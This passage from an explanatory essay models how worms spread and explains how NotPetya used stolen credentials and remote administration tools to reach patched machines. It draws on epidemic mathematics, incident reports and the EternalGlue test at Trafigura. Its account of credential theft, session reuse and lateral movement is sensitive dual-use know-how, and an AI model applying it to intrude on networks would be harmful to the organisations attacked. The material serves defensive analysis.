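# Stolen credentials and lateral movement in self-spreading malware

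## Exploits, patches and the number of machines a worm can infect

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person acting at each step. The worms Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and WannaCry (2017) each infected tens or hundreds of thousands of machines within days, entering through flaws in widely used software. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to run an attacker's instructions on a machine. A patch is the software maker's fix for the flaw, and installing it stops the exploit from working on that machine. Owners are often slow to install patches, though, and all three worms used one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws, often with a patch available, that are still present on many machines.

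A worm can also enter a machine by logging in with a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a password hash (the scrambled form in which a system stores a password), a session token or a key. Anyone using an account with administrator rights on a machine can install software, change settings and often retrieve credentials left behind by other people's logins. Most large organisations join their Windows machines into a domain, a centrally managed group in which one account can work on many machines and a few accounts have administrator rights on all of them. Their technical staff manage these machines with remote administration tools, which are ordinary programs for running commands and installing software from a distance.

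Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same or a connected network. An attacker can do it with an exploit or a credential, and the choice matters a good deal for how far a worm spreads. An exploit works only on machines that still have the flaw. These machines make up the unpatched pool, which has a definite size and normally shrinks, limiting how many machines a worm can infect with that exploit.

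### The arithmetic of a scanning worm

The simplest worms scan. Every infected machine sends probes to random addresses, and any probe that lands on an unpatched machine infects it. Suppose a network has A addresses, V of them belonging to unpatched machines, and each infected machine sends s probes a minute. Write I for the number of machines infected so far. That leaves V − I machines still to infect, so a single probe has a chance of (V − I)/A of hitting one. One infected machine then produces s(V − I)/A new infections a minute, and all I of them together produce

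dI/dt = (s/A) × I × (V − I)

*On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) derived the equation from the scan rate and the size of the address space. The equation has the same form as the classical epidemic model for infectious diseases.

Early in an outbreak I is tiny and V − I is nearly V, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially at the rate r = sV/A. Later the factor V − I heads towards zero and the growth dies away. Starting from I₀ infected machines, the solution is

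I(t) = V / (1 + (V/I₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at V.

If a network has 10,000 addresses and 300 unpatched machines, and each infected machine sends 10 probes a minute, then r = 10 × 300 / 10,000 = 0.3 a minute. Starting from one infected machine, the number of infected machines at first doubles about every 2.3 minutes, and it reaches half of the 300 after ln(299)/0.3, or about 19 minutes.

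| Minutes | Machines infected | Chance that a probe finds a new victim | New infections a minute | Machines infected if only 150 had been unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 2.8% | 5.3 | 4 |
| 19 | 150 | 1.5% | 22.5 | 16 |
| 25 | 257 | 0.4% | 11 | 33 |
| 30 | 289 | 0.1% | 3 | 56 |
| 38 | 299 | 0.01% | 0.3 | 100 |

By minute 30, only about ten unpatched machines remain uninfected. The infected machines now send almost 2,900 probes a minute, nearly twice as many as at minute 19, but infect only three new machines. This is depletion, the slowing and end of a worm's spread as infection and patching use up the pool of unpatched machines.

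The last column shows the benefit of patching early. With only 150 unpatched machines, the worm can infect at most 150, and r drops to 0.15 because each probe is half as likely to reach a vulnerable machine. The worm now takes 33 minutes to infect half of the vulnerable machines, rather than 19. Someone who notices it at minute 19 has 16 infected machines to clean up instead of 150.

Faster scanning raises r but does not change V. In *A General Methodology for Deriving Network Propagation Models of Computer Worms*, Bardhan, Montgomery and colleagues (2019) ran eight simulated outbreaks at the US standards institute NIST, on networks of 64,000 or 128,000 machines, with a quarter or three quarters of them susceptible and a scan rate of 10 or 50. Every run levelled off at exactly the number of susceptible machines, from 16,000 to 96,000, and a logistic curve fitted each run with an error below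 4%. The scan rate had the largest effect on how soon the runs levelled off. This is probably partly because Bardhan and colleagues varied the scan rate fivefold and the susceptible share only threefold, and the formula for r multiplies the two. They also switched off patching for these runs, so the results test the model's arithmetic more than how well it describes real outbreaks.

The Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server software, is about as close to an experiment on the number of vulnerable machines (V) as the open internet is likely to provide. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the logistic curve to the probes that one site received during the outbreak of 19 July 2001. Each infected server at first infected about 1.8 others an hour. (Zou and colleagues later used 360,000 vulnerable machines and 358 probes a minute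 from each infected machine, which gives the same rate across the internet's 4.3 billion addresses.) The worm was designed to stop spreading at midnight, and it started again on 1 August at a rate of about 0.7. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the slower spread to owners having fixed their servers in the eleven days between, leaving a little under 40% as many vulnerable as before.

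### WannaCry

WannaCry is a modern example of a worm that spread by exploit alone, without needing passwords. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for several flaws in the Windows component that shares files and printers across a network. The worst of them, according to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), could let an attacker run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages. WannaCry appeared in May, about eight weeks after the patch, and used EternalBlue, an exploit for this flaw, to spread between machines. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, report that it affected more than 300,000 devices in 150 countries within a few days.

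All of those machines were unpatched, though not always through neglect. ManageEngine's *MS17-010 Bulletin Details*, a list from a company that sells patching software, includes updates for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 with the worm's name in their titles. Microsoft had ended regular support for both systems years before, and most people still running them had no patch to install until the worm was already spreading.

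The WannaCry outbreak is a poor test of depletion. The worm's code checked whether a certain web domain was online and quit if it was, and a security researcher registered that domain on the first day, so the outbreak didn't show how close the worm would have come to the most machines it could infect. To get their data, Chernikova and colleagues released WannaCry in a closed laboratory, on virtual machines that had the flaw and no connection to the outside. They varied how intensively the worm scanned and recorded the traffic.

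Two patterns in the recordings did not fit the simple curve. The gaps between an infected machine's attempts were very uneven, as if the worm lay dormant and then resumed, and a machine's last attempt usually came long before the recording ended. Chernikova and colleagues therefore sorted machines into four groups: susceptible, infected, infected but dormant, and recovered. Infected machines infect susceptible ones at a rate β, go dormant at a rate γ₁ and recover for good at a rate μ. Dormant machines become active again at a rate γ₂. They call the model SIIDR, after the groups' initials. It did better than three standard epidemic models on a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

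Their model also gives a reproduction number, the average number of further machines that one infected machine infects before it is removed. At the start of an outbreak, this number is β/μ. The dormant state does not appear in the formula because dormancy delays a machine's probes without changing the total time it spends scanning before it recovers, which averages 1/μ.

In the worked example above, β is the early growth rate of 0.3 a minute. Suppose technicians clean and patch each infected machine after ten minutes on average. Then μ is 0.1 a minute and the reproduction number starts at 3. It falls as the worm infects more machines, reaching 1 when 100 susceptible machines are left. After that, technicians clean infected machines faster than new ones appear, and the exploit-only worm dies out with about 18 of the 300 machines never infected. If the organisation had patched 200 of the 300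 beforehand, the reproduction number would have started at 1 and there would have been no significant outbreak.

The fitted rates may not be reliable. Chernikova and colleagues equate recovery with patching, but they count a machine as recovered when it falls silent, so μ measures how soon copies of the worm stopped probing. Busy administrators may take much longer to patch their machines. The test network was also small, with 51 virtual machines, and on average only about a quarter of them caught the worm even though all ran a vulnerable version of Windows. Some may have been immune for unknown reasons. If so, V in a real network could be well below the number of unpatched machines.

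### Where the simple curve fails

The logistic equation treats V as fixed for the length of the outbreak. This is wrong for a worm that takes hours or days to spread, because people start patching once they hear about it. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, noticed that Code Red's probes declined during the last hours of 19 July, before the worm's built-in stop at midnight. The logistic equation can't account for this decline, because its curve levels off but never falls. Probes from more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped appearing by then, because owners had patched or rebooted the machines or network operators had filtered their traffic.

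Zou and colleagues therefore added two factors to the equation. People remove both infected and still-vulnerable machines from circulation, and do so faster as news of the worm spreads. The worm's own traffic also clogs routers, which slows its scanning. With both factors included, growth slows once the worm has infected about half the population. In their model, Code Red had reached only about 60% of susceptible servers at a time when Staniford and colleagues estimated it was close to saturation.

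The 60% figure is uncertain. Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to make the curve match the data, and Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, thought it unclear how Zou's group had derived its equation for patching. Still, some correction in this direction seems unavoidable because so many machines dropped out during the day.

The August outbreak doesn't fit the logistic model well either. In that model, the ceiling and the growth rate should fall by the same proportion. Serazzi and Zanero report about 359,000 infected hosts in July and a peak of 275,000 in August, a fall of roughly a quarter, but the growth rates imply that the pool of vulnerable machines had shrunk by some 60%. The July outbreak may have stopped short of its ceiling. The counts may also be distorted because they are of internet addresses, which providers reassign, so one machine can be counted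 several times. The fall in the growth rate is good evidence that patching slowed Code Red, but these figures are too imprecise to give the size of the pool to two digits.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, shows the effect of congestion by itself. A patch for the flaw had existed since the previous summer, but the worm spread much too fast for anyone to patch in response. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Serazzi and Zanero show that its probes followed the logistic curve at first and then departed from it. After about three minutes the infected machines were sending over 55 million probes a second, and parts of the internet had no bandwidth left to carry more. In Serazzi and Zanero's model, which limits the traffic between networks, the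 worm slows down but keeps spreading. Congestion therefore delays a worm but does little to protect the machines it reaches last.

A second weakness of the equation is its assumption that any infected machine can reach any other with equal ease. This is reasonable for a small office network but not for a large company, where firewalls separate departments and a few servers exchange traffic with thousands of machines while most machines communicate with only a handful. Code Red II, a separate worm that followed Code Red in August 2001, tried nearby addresses more often than distant ones, which helped it spread because vulnerable machines tend to cluster. Staniford and colleagues thought a worm like this was considerably harder to model, because its spread depends on where the clusters are.

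Chernikova and colleagues used traffic records from a large retail company to draw six maps of which machines communicate with which, the largest with about 620,000 machines and 6.8 million links. They then simulated outbreaks on these maps using SIIDR. On one map, a strong attack infected 97% of machines when there were no defences. Securing just 50 well-chosen machines, 0.08% of the total, reduced that to 1%. The worm had been spreading between parts of the network through a few highly connected machines, and without them it couldn't reach most of the unpatched pool. This is the most striking case in the paper and it comes from a simulation, so an ordinary company shouldn't expect quite so much from 50 patches. But where connections are uneven, it matters which machines an organisation patches as well as how many.

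All of these corrections make the outbreak slower or smaller than the logistic curve predicts. None of them lets the worm infect more than V machines, because they all keep the original model's assumption that a machine without the flaw cannot be infected. Zou and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their 2006 paper. They leave invulnerable computers out of the model, so they count 360,000 machines for Code Red even though millions of Windows web servers were online that day. The assumption is reasonable for a worm that has only an exploit.

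V is no longer a reasonable upper limit on the number of machines a worm can infect once the worm can steal credentials. A patch corrects how a machine handles a malicious message, but it doesn't change which passwords the machine accepts, and a fully patched machine still has to let its administrators log in. NotPetya, which appeared about six weeks after WannaCry, also carried EternalBlue, but it collected credentials from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others as well. A worm like that could infect any patched machine among the other 9,700 addresses in the worked example.

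## How NotPetya spread to patched machines

NotPetya struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and reached other countries within hours. It encrypted files and damaged the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, then demanded payment in bitcoin. Paying was probably useless. *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports no evidence of any relationship between the encryption key and the victim's identification number, so the attackers may have had no way to recover the files. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian military. Microsoft calls the worm Petya, after older ransomware that it shares code with.

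### Entry through a software update

The first machines to run NotPetya belonged to customers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to deal with the tax authorities. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* describes what investigators from the network company Cisco found on M.E.Doc's servers a few days later. An intruder had stolen an administrator's credentials, logged in to the update server and redirected customers' update requests to another machine. The intruder had also been adding a backdoor, hidden code that runs an outsider's commands, to M.E.Doc updates since April, and the worm appears to have reached customers through it. The redirection lasted from 9:11 to 12:31 UTC, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period.

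On the day of the attack, Lewis (2017) reported in *Live Incident Blog*, for the security firm NCC Group, some evidence of infection by email. Talos later attributed such reports to different malware that had probably reached some of the same machines by email, and concluded that every initial NotPetya installation came through M.E.Doc. Microsoft had direct evidence of the M.E.Doc route for only a few infections. Kryptos Logic reached a similar view in *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017). It reasoned that because the worm searched only internal networks, malicious documents were unlikely to have infected so many organisations so quickly, whereas an attack on an update system could have.

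M.E.Doc ran the worm as part of an update, and would have done so even on a fully patched machine. The first machine infected in each organisation therefore didn't need to have the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used.

### From one machine to the next

Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack*, from February 2018, divides the worm's movement inside an organisation into three phases. The worm finds machines to attack (targeting), obtains the rights it needs on them (privilege acquisition), and starts a copy of itself there (process execution).

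An infected office PC found targets by probing the other addresses on its own segment of the network. It also collected the addresses of machines it had recently communicated with, and refreshed that list every three minutes. Both details come from *A Closer Look at Petya's/NotPetya's Network Spreading Code*, an analysis by the security firm eSentire. A segment often has room for about 250 machines, so the 10,000-address network in the earlier worked example would have about 40 segments. A PC that probed only its own segment would cover 2.5% of the network.

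A domain controller checks logins for a whole domain, and in many organisations it also assigns network addresses to other machines. A server that assigns addresses keeps a record of which machines hold which addresses, across every segment it serves. When NotPetya infected such a server, it read the record and probed every machine listed. On the 10,000-address network, a single infected server could supply 40 times as many targets as a PC. Domain controllers were also valuable in the next phase, because the administrators who log in to them tend to have rights throughout the domain.

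NotPetya differed most from WannaCry in how it acquired privileges. While users are logged on, Windows keeps their credentials in memory so that they don't have to type a password every time they open a file on another machine. NotPetya copied these credentials with a built-in tool and also took some passwords that users had saved on the machine. It could also reuse a live session to connect to other machines as the logged-on user, without learning the password. According to Microsoft, this worked so often because many users had administrator rights on their own PCs and open sessions on several other machines, so a credential from one machine was likely to give the same access elsewhere.

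Once a target accepted the login, the worm copied itself across by ordinary file sharing. It then started the copy remotely with either PsExec, a Microsoft administration tool that it carried with it, or a management component built into Windows. Patches did not block these steps because the worm was using a valid login from an account with the right to install and run programs, not exploiting a software flaw.

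Microsoft regards this third phase as a poor place to stop an attack, because an organisation that manages its machines remotely has to leave at least one such tool working, and an attacker with valid credentials can use it. CISA nevertheless recommended blocking PsExec and restricting the Windows component. Microsoft's argument seems stronger against a human intruder, who can look for a third tool if two are blocked, than against NotPetya, which had only two built in.

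NotPetya used two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, against machines that it couldn't enter with a credential. Microsoft's March 2017 patch fixed the flaws behind both. According to Microsoft, neither exploit affected Windows 10, so the worm depended entirely on credentials to spread to Windows 10 machines.

Published accounts disagree about the order in which NotPetya used these methods. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017), an early summary, describes the worm as trying the exploits first and stolen credentials if those failed. Igal Gofman, a Microsoft security researcher who watched the worm's network traffic in a laboratory, found that it tried credentials first, with the exploits as an optional last step. He adds that the steps ran in parallel against many targets, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lewis's outline of the program also lists stolen credentials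 before the exploits, and on balance the evidence favours that order. An unpatched victim was therefore not necessarily infected by an exploit, because it may have accepted a stolen login before any exploit reached it.

### Why one machine could open the rest

An exploit and a stolen credential are more useful together than either is alone. To copy other people's credentials out of memory, NotPetya needed a privilege that Windows normally gives only to administrators, so it couldn't do this from an ordinary user's account. On unpatched machines, EternalBlue gave it that privilege by exploiting a flaw in a part of Windows that runs with full control of the computer. The worm could therefore exploit one unpatched machine, read the credentials of everyone logged on there, and use them to log in to patched machines. It could then look for more credentials on each of those machines and use them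 to enter others, a process called credential chaining.

Within days of the outbreak, Kryptos Logic described the simplest case, in which one PC lacks the patch and has a shared domain account active on it. From that PC, the worm may compromise most of the local network, even if every other machine is up to date. The same can happen on a fully patched network if the worm arrives on a PC where an administrator is logged on, as it could through the M.E.Doc update.

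Microsoft reports that one organisation had installed the March patch on 97% of its machines, yet NotPetya still spread throughout the organisation. In the previous section's worked example, which has nearly the same proportion of patched machines, a worm with only EternalBlue would have infected only the 300 unpatched machines.

A rough calculation shows how much patching still helps. Suppose all 10,000 addresses belong to machines, and that on one machine in a hundred, chosen at random, someone is logged on whose account has administrator rights everywhere. If the worm infects n machines by exploit, the chance that at least one of them has such a session is

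1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Machines infected by exploit | Chance of finding a network-wide administrator | Machines infected if it finds none | Machines infected if it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 300 | up to 10,000 |
| 30 | 26% | 30 | up to 10,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 3 | up to 10,000 |

Patching 297 of the 300 machines reduces the chance of a network-wide infection from 95% to 3%, but it doesn't reduce the maximum size of the infection. In the exploit-only model, by contrast, each extra patched machine lowers that maximum by one.

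These percentages are probably too optimistic for a real network, because they count only direct theft of the most powerful accounts' credentials. A worm can also reach those accounts in stages, with each stage giving it more machines to search. For example, it might steal the credentials of a technician who looks after 50 PCs, then find a domain administrator logged on to one of them.

### Limits on its use of credentials

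NotPetya was a scripted worm, with its targets, methods and order of steps fixed in advance, and it missed many opportunities. Microsoft points out that it could steal credentials from memory only for accounts with an active session. If an administrator had logged off before the worm arrived, that account was usually safe from it.

Gofman's laboratory tests suggest a tighter limit. Besides the account it was already running under, the worm tried only one stolen account on other machines, apparently the last one in memory. On a server with ten people logged on, it might therefore have used a clerk's account and not a domain administrator's.

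Microsoft's overview, published about seven months later, says more broadly that the worm impersonated any account that was logged on. Gofman was reporting early results from his own test machines, and he wrote only that the worm "seems" to have the single-account limit. The two descriptions may also refer to different mechanisms, since reusing a live session differs from logging in with a copied password. But Gofman is the only one of these writers who reports watching which accounts the worm tried. If he is right, NotPetya did its damage with a fairly small share of the credentials it had collected.

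NotPetya also had limited time to find a useful credential on an infected machine. Microsoft found that it scheduled each machine to restart between 10 and 60 minutes after infection. Where NotPetya had the necessary rights, the restart left the computer unusable, so it could no longer infect others.

The worm also stayed mostly within the organisations it had entered. Lewis observed it contacting only internal machines, whereas WannaCry had probed random addresses across the internet. But according to eSentire's reading of the code, the list of recent contacts could include outside machines, such as a supplier's server with an open connection to an infected PC, and NotPetya would then have attacked them. Stolen credentials would rarely have worked there, so the worm would have needed one of the exploits. eWEEK reported that researchers at the security company Symantec thought the local searching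 and the large number of patched machines had together limited the outbreak.

### How far it spread, and by which route

Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered the worm, and then saw infections in another 64 countries, including Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Russia and the United States. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports that the worldwide total in Microsoft's data was below 20,000, less than a fifteenth of the 300,000 devices usually cited for WannaCry.

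These counts may be too high or too low. Microsoft counts a ransomware encounter when its security products detect or block the malware, so some of the counted machines may never have been infected. The counts may also miss machines running other companies' antivirus software. Counting organisations avoids part of the problem. According to Cisco Talos, Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

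The Innovator's *How Trafigura Put Its Cybersecurity To The Test* lists some of the multinational victims, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company TNT Express, and puts the total damage at more than $10 billion. Many other accounts repeat this figure without a source. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 *WIRED* article. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Spread over the 20,000 machines Microsoft counted, it would come to half a million dollars each, so either Microsoft's count is much too low or most of the cost came from interrupted business, and probably both.

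There appears to be no published count of how many of these machines the worm entered with a credential and how many with an exploit. Microsoft states that most of the spread in the attacks it investigated came from impersonating accounts, and CISA calls credential theft the most effective method "in most cases", but neither gives a number. Microsoft also has a stake in the answer, since it wrote the software with the flaw and sells protection against credential theft. CISA's agreement supports Microsoft's account a little, although its analysts worked with private companies and may not have reached their view independently.

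There are good reasons to believe the claim anyway. Microsoft notes that many organisations rushed to install the March patch after WannaCry. Six weeks later, NotPetya's exploits therefore worked on far fewer machines. The exploits were also unreliable. *EternalGlue part one* (Whitehouse, 2017), by NCC Group's technology chief, reports that attempts to exploit the EternalBlue flaw could succeed as rarely as one time in ten, whereas a valid login works reliably on any machine that accepts it. NotPetya also skipped the exploits when it found certain other programs running on the infected machine, but it could still use credentials to spread from there.

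If NotPetya had appeared before WannaCry, when more machines lacked the patch, exploits might well have accounted for most infections. The proportion of infections from exploits depends on how many machines still have the flaw and how widely administrator accounts are shared, and both vary a great deal between organisations.

### Laboratory runs of WannaCry and NotPetya

In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released both worms on a closed network and timed their spread. The network had 50 virtual machines running Windows 7 without the patch, all on one segment. The researchers infected one machine, and a small program on each machine watched for the worm and reported to a separate Linux computer, which neither worm could infect. They ran each experiment ten times.

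| Average over ten runs | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the second infection | about 1 to 4 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Time to infect all 50 machines | 836 seconds (14 minutes) | 1,454 seconds (24 minutes) |
| Machines that infected at least one other | more than 25 | 1 |

WannaCry attacked each machine as soon as it found it, and newly infected machines joined the attack. The number of new infections in each 100-second period rose until about the 700th second and then fell, as expected for logistic growth. However, Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear exponential growth on such a small network. NotPetya first checked every address on the segment, at about three seconds each, and then waited about five minutes before using its exploit. After that, it took only five seconds to infect each victim. The first machine infected the other 49 in about four minutes, before any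 of them had finished its own search.

NotPetya also tried to log in to the other machines with credentials from the first one, but every attempt failed. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely reason is that the test machines had no accounts in common, since the description of the network mentions no domain or administrators. Because the logins failed, all of the infections came from EternalBlue, and the worm would presumably have infected none of the other 49 machines if they had been patched.

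The experiment therefore can't show which worm would spread faster through a company. It gave WannaCry ideal conditions and left NotPetya without its more effective method. In an office where the stolen credentials worked, NotPetya's first new infections would probably have come much sooner, because it tried to log in to other machines during the search rather than after the five-minute wait. The delay may also help explain why stolen credentials accounted for so much of the spread in June 2017. If the timing was similar outside the laboratory, any machine that restarted within 20 minutes of infection would never have used an exploit.

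The WannaCry runs may also explain why so few of the vulnerable machines in Chernikova and colleagues' laboratory appeared to catch the worm. Nguyen and colleagues infected all 50 of their vulnerable machines. They point out that Chernikova's group counted a machine as infected only when it began scanning, and so would have missed any infected machines that did not scan. Some machines in the new runs crashed during the attack, but they restarted and could still be infected. If this explanation is right, there is less reason to think that the number of machines an exploit can infect is well below the number that are unpatched.

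### EternalGlue on a working company network

A more realistic test needs a network with real employees, shared accounts and years of accumulated settings. Few companies would allow a worm on such a network, but Trafigura, a global commodities trader, did. Its head of information security, Mark Swift, believed the company's defences would have held against NotPetya but could not check. In June 2017 he asked NCC Group to build a copy that would spread in the same way, destroy nothing and report every move. The copy was called EternalGlue, and NCC Group's *Running the risk* identifies Trafigura as the client.

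NCC Group's engineers began work that July and rewrote the worm from scratch so that they knew what every line did. Whitehouse lists the safeguards, which included a fixed list of addresses the program was allowed to contact, a limit on its network traffic, regular status reports and a way to stop and remove it remotely. The program shut itself down if it lost contact with its monitoring server. Trafigura also excluded critical systems such as those in its mines and fuel terminals.

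EternalGlue was a stronger worm than NotPetya, which it copied. Swift told The Innovator that the team had found and corrected mistakes in how NotPetya scanned and how it stole live sessions. EternalGlue's results are therefore better evidence of what a competent credential-stealing worm can do than of what NotPetya would have done to Trafigura.

The clearest result came from a test that Brough describes in *EternalGlue revisited*, run on part of Trafigura's engineering network that was isolated from the rest of the company. NCC Group's program, EternalGlue, started on one machine under an account with few rights. It found three unpatched machines and used its exploit to take full control of them. Within ten minutes it had spread across the department's network with stolen credentials, and two minutes later it reached the domain controller. When Trafigura stopped the test after 45 minutes,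 EternalGlue had infected all 107 machines.

If those three machines were the only ones without the patch, about 97% of the network was patched, much as in the organisation Microsoft described. A worm that used only the exploit would have infected four machines, including the one where it started, and the other 103 infections would have needed a credential. Brough does not say how many machines were unpatched in all, so this is only the most striking of the possible readings.

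Antivirus software interfered with other runs. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a conference talk by two of the developers, Aaron Adams and Cedric Halbronn, who said the company's antivirus software stopped their first test completely. On the second run, it mistook a harmless component for malware, and the developers had to alter the program before it would run. (Brough's account puts the successful engineering test first and the adjustments afterwards, so the two accounts may number the tests differently.) NotPetya would also have had to get past the antivirus software on each machine, though for a few hours on 27 June it had the advantage of being new.

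The run on the main corporate network took place on 8 November 2018. For half an hour nothing happened. Then the program found an unpatched computer in Switzerland, exploited it and gained high privileges. The people watching expected it to spread immediately, but it stalled because of a security setting whose effect Trafigura hadn't fully understood.

A setting recorded in the logs that Adams and Halbronn described probably stopped EternalGlue from spreading. Trafigura had marked certain accounts as sensitive, which in a Windows domain stops one machine from presenting such an account's identity to another on the user's behalf. The developers thought that the worm would have spread without this protection. EternalGlue had taken over an unpatched machine with important accounts on it, as NotPetya needed to do at the start, but it couldn't use those accounts elsewhere even though their credentials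 were in memory.

The team then started the program on other machines and under more powerful accounts, increasing the exposure each time. A configuration mistake in a network that Trafigura used for software development finally let it spread, and from there it infected more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. The client, speaking at the same conference, attributed the spread to an error in Active Directory, the Windows service that stores a domain's accounts and permissions.

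The team had kept changing the starting conditions until one set worked, so that figure shows how quickly a worm can use a mistake once it finds one, but is little evidence of how likely NotPetya would have been to find this one. None of the accounts gives the size of the corporate network, so we can't tell what share of it the 200 machines represented. However, EternalGlue's safeguards limited where it could go, and a real worm would not have had them.

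Adams and Halbronn found that NotPetya's spread depended almost entirely on the account it ran under. It didn't spread from standard users without administrator rights on their machines, but it spread every time from an account with administrator rights everywhere. They also said that, in a fully patched environment, the program "will not get through anything". This is consistent with the findings above if they meant a start from an ordinary account. Such an account gives the worm no access to other people's credentials, so it needs an unpatched machine to get its first useful ones. It doesn't need one if it arrives on a machine where an administrator is logged on.

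A company could therefore have blocked one of NotPetya's two ways to reach its credentials, but only by patching every machine. Swift told The Innovator that Trafigura had considered 99.9% compliance good enough in some areas until the test changed its view. On a network of 10,000 machines, 99.9% compliance leaves ten unpatched, and EternalGlue had found three unpatched machines on the engineering network.

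## The view that shared access, not patching, sets the limit

On one view, the maximum number of machines a credential-stealing worm can infect depends on which accounts can log in where, and very little on how many machines lack a patch. The credentials on infected machines give access to other machines, which in many companies far outnumber the unpatched ones. Patching doesn't reduce the number of machines these credentials can reach, and ordinary office work can increase it during an outbreak.

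### The credential graph

We can find this set with a directed graph, in which each link works in one direction only. Each machine is a point, and an arrow runs from machine A to machine B if someone in control of A could recover a credential there with enough rights to install and run a program on B. A technician's password left on a receptionist's PC may give access to the payroll server, even if nothing on the payroll server gives access to the receptionist's PC.

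Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, bases his analysis on a graph of this kind. Credential chaining is when a worm follows the arrows from machine to machine. The credential-reachable set of a starting machine contains every machine that a chain of arrows from it leads to, however long the chain.

The calculation is simple if the access data exist. It starts with the infected machines, lists the accounts whose credentials are on them, adds every machine those accounts can control, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) uses the fraction of machines reached as a measure of a network's vulnerability. However, it links each user to every machine the user may access, as if the user's credentials were available on all of them. This overstates the danger, because a worm can steal a credential only from a machine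 where someone has used or stored it. Powell's arrows from machine A to machine B require both a recoverable credential on A and administrator rights on B.

Patching machine B changes neither of these. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, point out that credential chaining exploits no weakness in the login system, since most modern systems trust a computer to act for whoever is logged in to it.

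A worm that has both an exploit and a way to steal credentials can infect at most the unpatched machines plus every machine it can reach with credentials, starting from those machines or from the one where it first arrived.

### How small clusters join into a large one

The credential-reachable set can grow very suddenly as people gain access to more machines. Suppose each newly infected machine opens z others on average. The first machine leads to z more, those lead to z², and so on, so the expected total is

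1 + z + z² + z³ + … = 1/(1 − z)

as long as z is below 1. With half a link per machine the worm infects two machines on average, and with 0.9 links it infects ten. Above 1 the sum has no limit. A chain that survives its first few steps then keeps going until it has covered a substantial share of the network.

Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, derive the point at which this large cluster, or giant component, appears. If the arrows run between machines at random, it appears at z = 1, and the share S of the network that a worm can reach from it satisfies

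S = 1 − e^(−zS)

S is also the chance that a randomly chosen starting machine leads into the large cluster. On a network of 10,000 machines, the formulas give these results:

| Average links per machine | Spread from one random starting machine |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 machines on average |
| 0.9 | 10 machines on average |
| 1.1 | 18% chance of reaching about 1,800 machines |
| 1.5 | 58% chance of reaching about 5,800 machines |
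| 2 | 80% chance of reaching about 8,000 machines |

When the average number of access links rises from 0.9 to 1.1, an outbreak that would have reached about ten machines could reach nearly two thousand. This average works much like the reproduction number of an exploit-only worm, except that patching doesn't lower it.

Companies can easily cross the threshold because one account often has rights on many machines. *Random Oxford Graphs* gives the condition for a random graph with two kinds of points, which here would be machines and accounts. A giant component appears when the average number of links from one kind, multiplied by the average number from the other, exceeds 1. Suppose one machine in ten holds an administrator's credential, and each credential gives access to eight machines. The product is 0.8, and outbreaks stay small. If the company then gives each administrator 20 machines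 to look after, a change that would look harmless to the person making it, the product rises to 2.

In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) looked for the threshold in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used records from a single working day, when about 8,300 users logged in to some 9,900 computers, and connected two computers whenever the same account had used both. They then simulated the same limit on how many accounts' credentials each computer could keep and how many computers each account could be logged in to. The largest cluster grew from 26 computers with a limit of three to 1,476 with a limit of five.

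The random model predicts a jump of this kind. Suppose n computers each hold the credentials of d users, chosen at random from m. Each credential is then on nd/m computers on average, and each of those computers holds d − 1 other credentials, so each step of the chain multiplies the number of exposed credentials by d(d − 1)n/m. Hagberg and colleagues set n at 1,000 and m at roughly 10,000 because about 9,000 of the computers had only one user and so could not connect clusters. The multiplier is 0.6 when d is 3, 1.2 when d is 4 and 2 when d is 5.

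When Hagberg and colleagues limited only the number of credentials on each computer, the sudden jump disappeared. A few accounts logged in to so many computers that they connected most of the clusters by themselves. Keeping the largest cluster below a tenth of its usual size would have required a limit of two credentials per computer, which the researchers thought impractical. Real networks may therefore have no safe region below the threshold unless someone restricts the most widely used accounts.

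The clusters Hagberg and colleagues found are larger than the sets of machines a worm could infect, because they counted every login as a two-way link. An ordinary employee who logs in to a shared server usually can't install programs on it. Their results are therefore better evidence for how abruptly clusters merge than for how many machines a worm would reach.

### An administrator credential valid on 4,000 machines

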